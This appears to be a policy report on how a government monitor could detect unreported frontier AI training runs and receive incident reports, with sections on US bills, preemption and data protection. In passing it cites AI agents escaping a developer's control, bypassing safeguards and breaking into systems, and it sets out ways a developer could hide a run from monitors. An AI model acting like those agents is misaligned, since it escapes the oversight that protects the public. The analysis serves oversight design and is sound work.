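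A fine deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Suppose hiding a run saves a company $5 million in delays and legal work, and the monitor has a 20% chance of discovering it. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $200,000, and hiding the run would be profitable even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company, $600 million, would deter it even if the chance of discovery were 1%. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of being caught, though mainly after an incident that alarms the public.

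### An unreported run of 5 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a new American law requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and Elm starts one of 5 × 10^26 without telling anyone. The run takes 100,000 chips about 145 days. Elm could use its own data centre, rent the chips from one cloud company, or split the run equally among six cloud companies, each of which would see about 8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold.

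| Source | Elm's own data centre | One cloud company | Six cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | No | Yes, if the company must report them | Only if someone combines all six |
| Chip sales | Show that Elm could do it | Show only what the cloud company owns | Same |
| Satellite pictures and permits | Show a site that is large enough | Can't link the site to Elm | Same |
| Site power meter | Shows training, which Elm does anyway | Shows training, but not whose | Same |
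| Readings from the chips | Yes, if Elm can't tamper with them | Yes | Each company finds one part |
| Employee | Yes, if one speaks | Same | Same |
| Auditor who adds up chip-hours | Yes, perhaps months late | Yes, from Elm's bills | Yes, if Elm discloses all its accounts |
| Subpoena | Only after someone suspects | Same | Same |

Under the rules in force in December 2026, the monitor would have the satellite pictures and perhaps an employee willing to talk. No American law requires the cloud company to report Elm, nobody has a right to install a meter at the site, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. If Elm used its own data centre and its staff kept quiet, the run would probably finish unnoticed.

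Protecting staff and auditing chip-hours would be the quickest improvements, because neither depends on unproven technology, and together they cover all three columns. The information they provide could still arrive too late, because the scale trigger requires notice before training begins. Apart from an employee who tells the monitor, only cloud bookings and chip deliveries could give that much warning, so the monitor should be entitled to learn of large orders for cloud computing or chips when customers place them.

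## Choosing a legal basis and protecting what is reported

No American law gives a monitor the right to learn about large orders for chips or cloud computing. A president could create that right by order, a state or Congress could pass a law, or companies could agree to share the information. The choice affects how soon the monitor gets the information and how easily it could lose access.

| Basis | How quickly someone can make it | Who can end it | Whether anyone can enforce it | Developers abroad |
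|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Weeks; the 2023 order produced a compulsory survey in 88 days | The president or a successor, in a day | Only if an existing statute backs it | As far as that statute goes |
| Voluntary agreement | Days to months | Either side | Not directly | Any that agree to take part |
| State law | Months to a few years | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Yes, in court | Those that do business in the state |
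| National statute | Often years; Congress has passed none for frontier AI | Congress | Yes, in court | Those that do business in the country |

The president can issue an executive order quickly because it needs nobody's agreement, but the order can only use powers that Congress has already granted. The 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act.

None of the four would reach a Chinese lab that trains and sells only in China. A national statute can at least make reporting a condition of doing business in a large market, which is how the EU reaches American developers. A state can try to do the same, but a company can leave a state more easily than a country.

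### The White House Accord

The newest voluntary basis is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

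The accord adds an independent committee of each company's board to the internal safeguards, checking team and outside assessment described earlier. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, the safeguards should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is very close to the incident trigger.

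But both sets of reviewers send their reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments involves sending anything to a government office. If an auditor found that a signatory's agent had broken into a hospital, the directors would hear about it, but the monitor might not. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no single testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor.

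Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its promises, but only if it learned of the breach. The accord may be most useful to a monitor as a first draft of binding rules, because the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

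### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. This is called preemption, and it matters to a monitor because the only binding American duties to report AI incidents come from state laws.

The White House first tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, and cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace a law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

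Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. His argument is strong, at least about the order, because a president can't cancel a state law by announcing a policy. The courts haven't tested the commission's theory. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled.

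Federal pressure can work against a state reporting bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

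Congress can preempt state AI laws but has not agreed to do so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Safety groups objected, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia as saying at a December debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

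Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override less state law but directly targets the monitor's sources of information. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" could be read to exempt laws already in force, but Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

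On November 19 Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. A state could then adopt a 24-hour deadline for harmless intrusions, which the July text would forbid. It would be difficult to decide which law is more protective, because a law with a shorter deadline may define an incident more narrowly. A court or agency would have to compare the laws clause by clause.

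California's SB 53 already lets developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard once Cal OES has designated it. Under the text on CounselStack, Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying. Companies therefore avoid filing twice, while the state still decides whether the federal standard qualifies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act probably would, since its deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and its list of incidents is broader.

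### What the federal bills would give a monitor

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | To Commerce, within 72 hours | Required, with forensic records preserved | To Commerce |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce; must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | No comparable duty announced | Registered with Commerce; must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
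| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it | Not passed | Private draft |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement that weight theft or loss of control cause death or injury. Under the bill, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on July 23, the same day as under New York's deadline, if the attack counted as "loss of control" and the prototype had passed 10^26 operations. The bill does not define "loss of control". Commerce could add questions to the report by regulation, such as whether the agent was still running.

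Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks of internal use every three months, unless Commerce agreed to another schedule. The bill counts a developer as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, a test that would cover an investor-funded lab. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York.

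The gaps are in the early stages. A registration lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts but not its training runs, so Commerce would have no right to be told that a model's development had begun, even though it could suspend that development. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

The bill's licensed evaluators would cover only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The evaluators would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and Commerce could order an extra assessment after an incident.

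The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, starts from the government's power to intervene. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports a revenue threshold of $500 million and a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill also aims to have incidents reported and forensic records preserved "so we actually learn from failures", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Preserving records is an advantage over the state laws, which do not require it.

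Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would give evaluators, whom the labs could pay, 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act starts the 72 hours when the evaluator determines that the risk exists. If an evaluator reached that conclusion on day 3 of a 30-day assessment, the report would be due on day 6 under the FRONTIER Act but not until day 33 under Anthropic's draft.

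Baker Botts explains that the draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would bar every federal agency except Commerce from seeking to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the full House could vote on it in December. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress convenes in January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may then advance a new version without Obernolte, with wider incident reporting and a duty to disclose the use of AI to build new models. That duty would be the first provision in any of these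 bills to address the automation trigger directly.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. At the December debate, Fiefia and Butler doubted that a comprehensive law would be enacted within a year. Even if the president signed the July text on July 1, 2027, Commerce would have until December 28 to open the channel for incident reports.

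### The dispute over new mandates

In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of imposing technical rules and approvals. But it worries that reporting may become a formality, with developers filing quarterly summaries "even when nothing has changed" and officials learning nothing from them. It also fears that five or ten more states will write their own definitions of a frontier model.

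The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, $561 billion of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The association's president, Matt Schruers, says that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, and that lawmakers should define what an AI audit measures before requiring one.

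Supporters reply that companies have had their chance to volunteer the information. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the July escape of OpenAI's agents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Fiefia defends state laws as experiments that Congress can learn from. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Public opinion also leans toward regulation, with 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, saying the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to a survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

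The cost argument is much weaker against reporting duties than against state AI laws in general. The $600 billion figure covers rules on everything from hiring software to chatbots, whereas a duty to report training runs and incidents would apply to perhaps eight large developers and few small businesses. But Schruers is right about audits, because without a standard to audit against, an auditor can only give an opinion.

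The form should be changed to address Reason's worry. A company with nothing new to report could sign a one-page nil report, and write a full summary only when a model, its permissions or its safeguards had changed.

### Whether the government can compel disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies' right not to speak, so a developer could argue that a law requiring it to describe its models' dangers violates that right. Two 2024 decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would support this argument. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the court kept in place a block on a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The state would have received those assessments in confidence, so secrecy alone doesn't answer the objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* the court sided with a social media company that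 objected to reporting how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

Both rules asked companies for judgements about controversial speech. Courts allow much more when the government requires plain facts about a company's own business, which listed companies, airlines and chemical plants routinely report. The start date of a training run, its compute estimate and the systems an agent entered are such facts. A requirement to report the developer's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is easier to challenge. SB 53's quarterly summaries fall somewhere between, though it helps that they summarise assessments the developer has made and concern what a model might do rather than what the public may read.

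In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities disclose the names of their major donors. The Court based its ruling on freedom of association, which an AI developer would struggle to invoke. But it also noted that the state had collected the names from every registered charity and had rarely used them to start an investigation. A monitor should therefore be able to show how it uses each item it demands, and should stop collecting items it never uses.

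### Guarding what companies report

A monitor's files would interest thieves, because a full incident report may describe which safeguard failed and how the agent bypassed it, and a notice about a training run may reveal where a company keeps its weights.

The first protection is an exemption from public-records laws, which SB 53 gives to both companies' reports and employees' disclosures. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts evaluators' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. An existing exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of what incident reports contain, though a requester could sue and a judge would then decide. Congress could remove this doubt by adding a one-sentence exemption for incident reports.

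SB 53's need-to-know limit on access covers only summaries of internal use, while the FRONTIER Act would apply such a limit to incident reports as well.

Classification is stricter still, but it requires staff to have security clearances and prevents the monitor from freely warning a hospital or a rival developer about what it has learned. The lawyers Slaughter and May interviewed raised a related problem with the June 2026 order, whose classified benchmark may leave developers with limited insight into the threshold that decides whether their models qualify. A monitor could keep the first notice of an incident unclassified and classify only material such as a working attack method.

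Governments sometimes fail to protect the confidential information they collect. The charity that challenged California's donor rule found nearly 2,000 confidential donor lists on the attorney general's public website. In 2016 hackers got into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders profited from company results that hadn't yet been published. In January 2024 intruders entered a system where CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the files, but it still had to warn the plants.

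Each extra copy adds risk. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports. Suppose that any office holding the reports has a 2% chance of a breach each year, independently of the others. With Commerce alone the risk is 2%. With ten states as well it is

1 − 0.98^11 ≈ 20%

and with all fifty it is about 64%. States could instead receive a short notice and read the logs on Commerce's system. The most sensitive records, such as training code or the details of security defences, could stay with the developer for examiners to read there.

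Secrecy also protects a monitor from scrutiny. Outsiders already can't check whether developers are complying with SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would not require the first summary of incidents to Congress and the president until January 1, 2028. If a disaster followed a report that officials had received but not acted on, the public would have reason to doubt any later assurances.

A monitor can publish a good deal about its own conduct without exposing a company. Every quarter it could state how many reports it received and investigated, how many days passed between each event and its report, and how many developers missed a deadline. Legislators with the right clearances could check those figures against a sample of the files. When a victim or a journalist had already made an incident public, the monitor could confirm the date it first heard of it.
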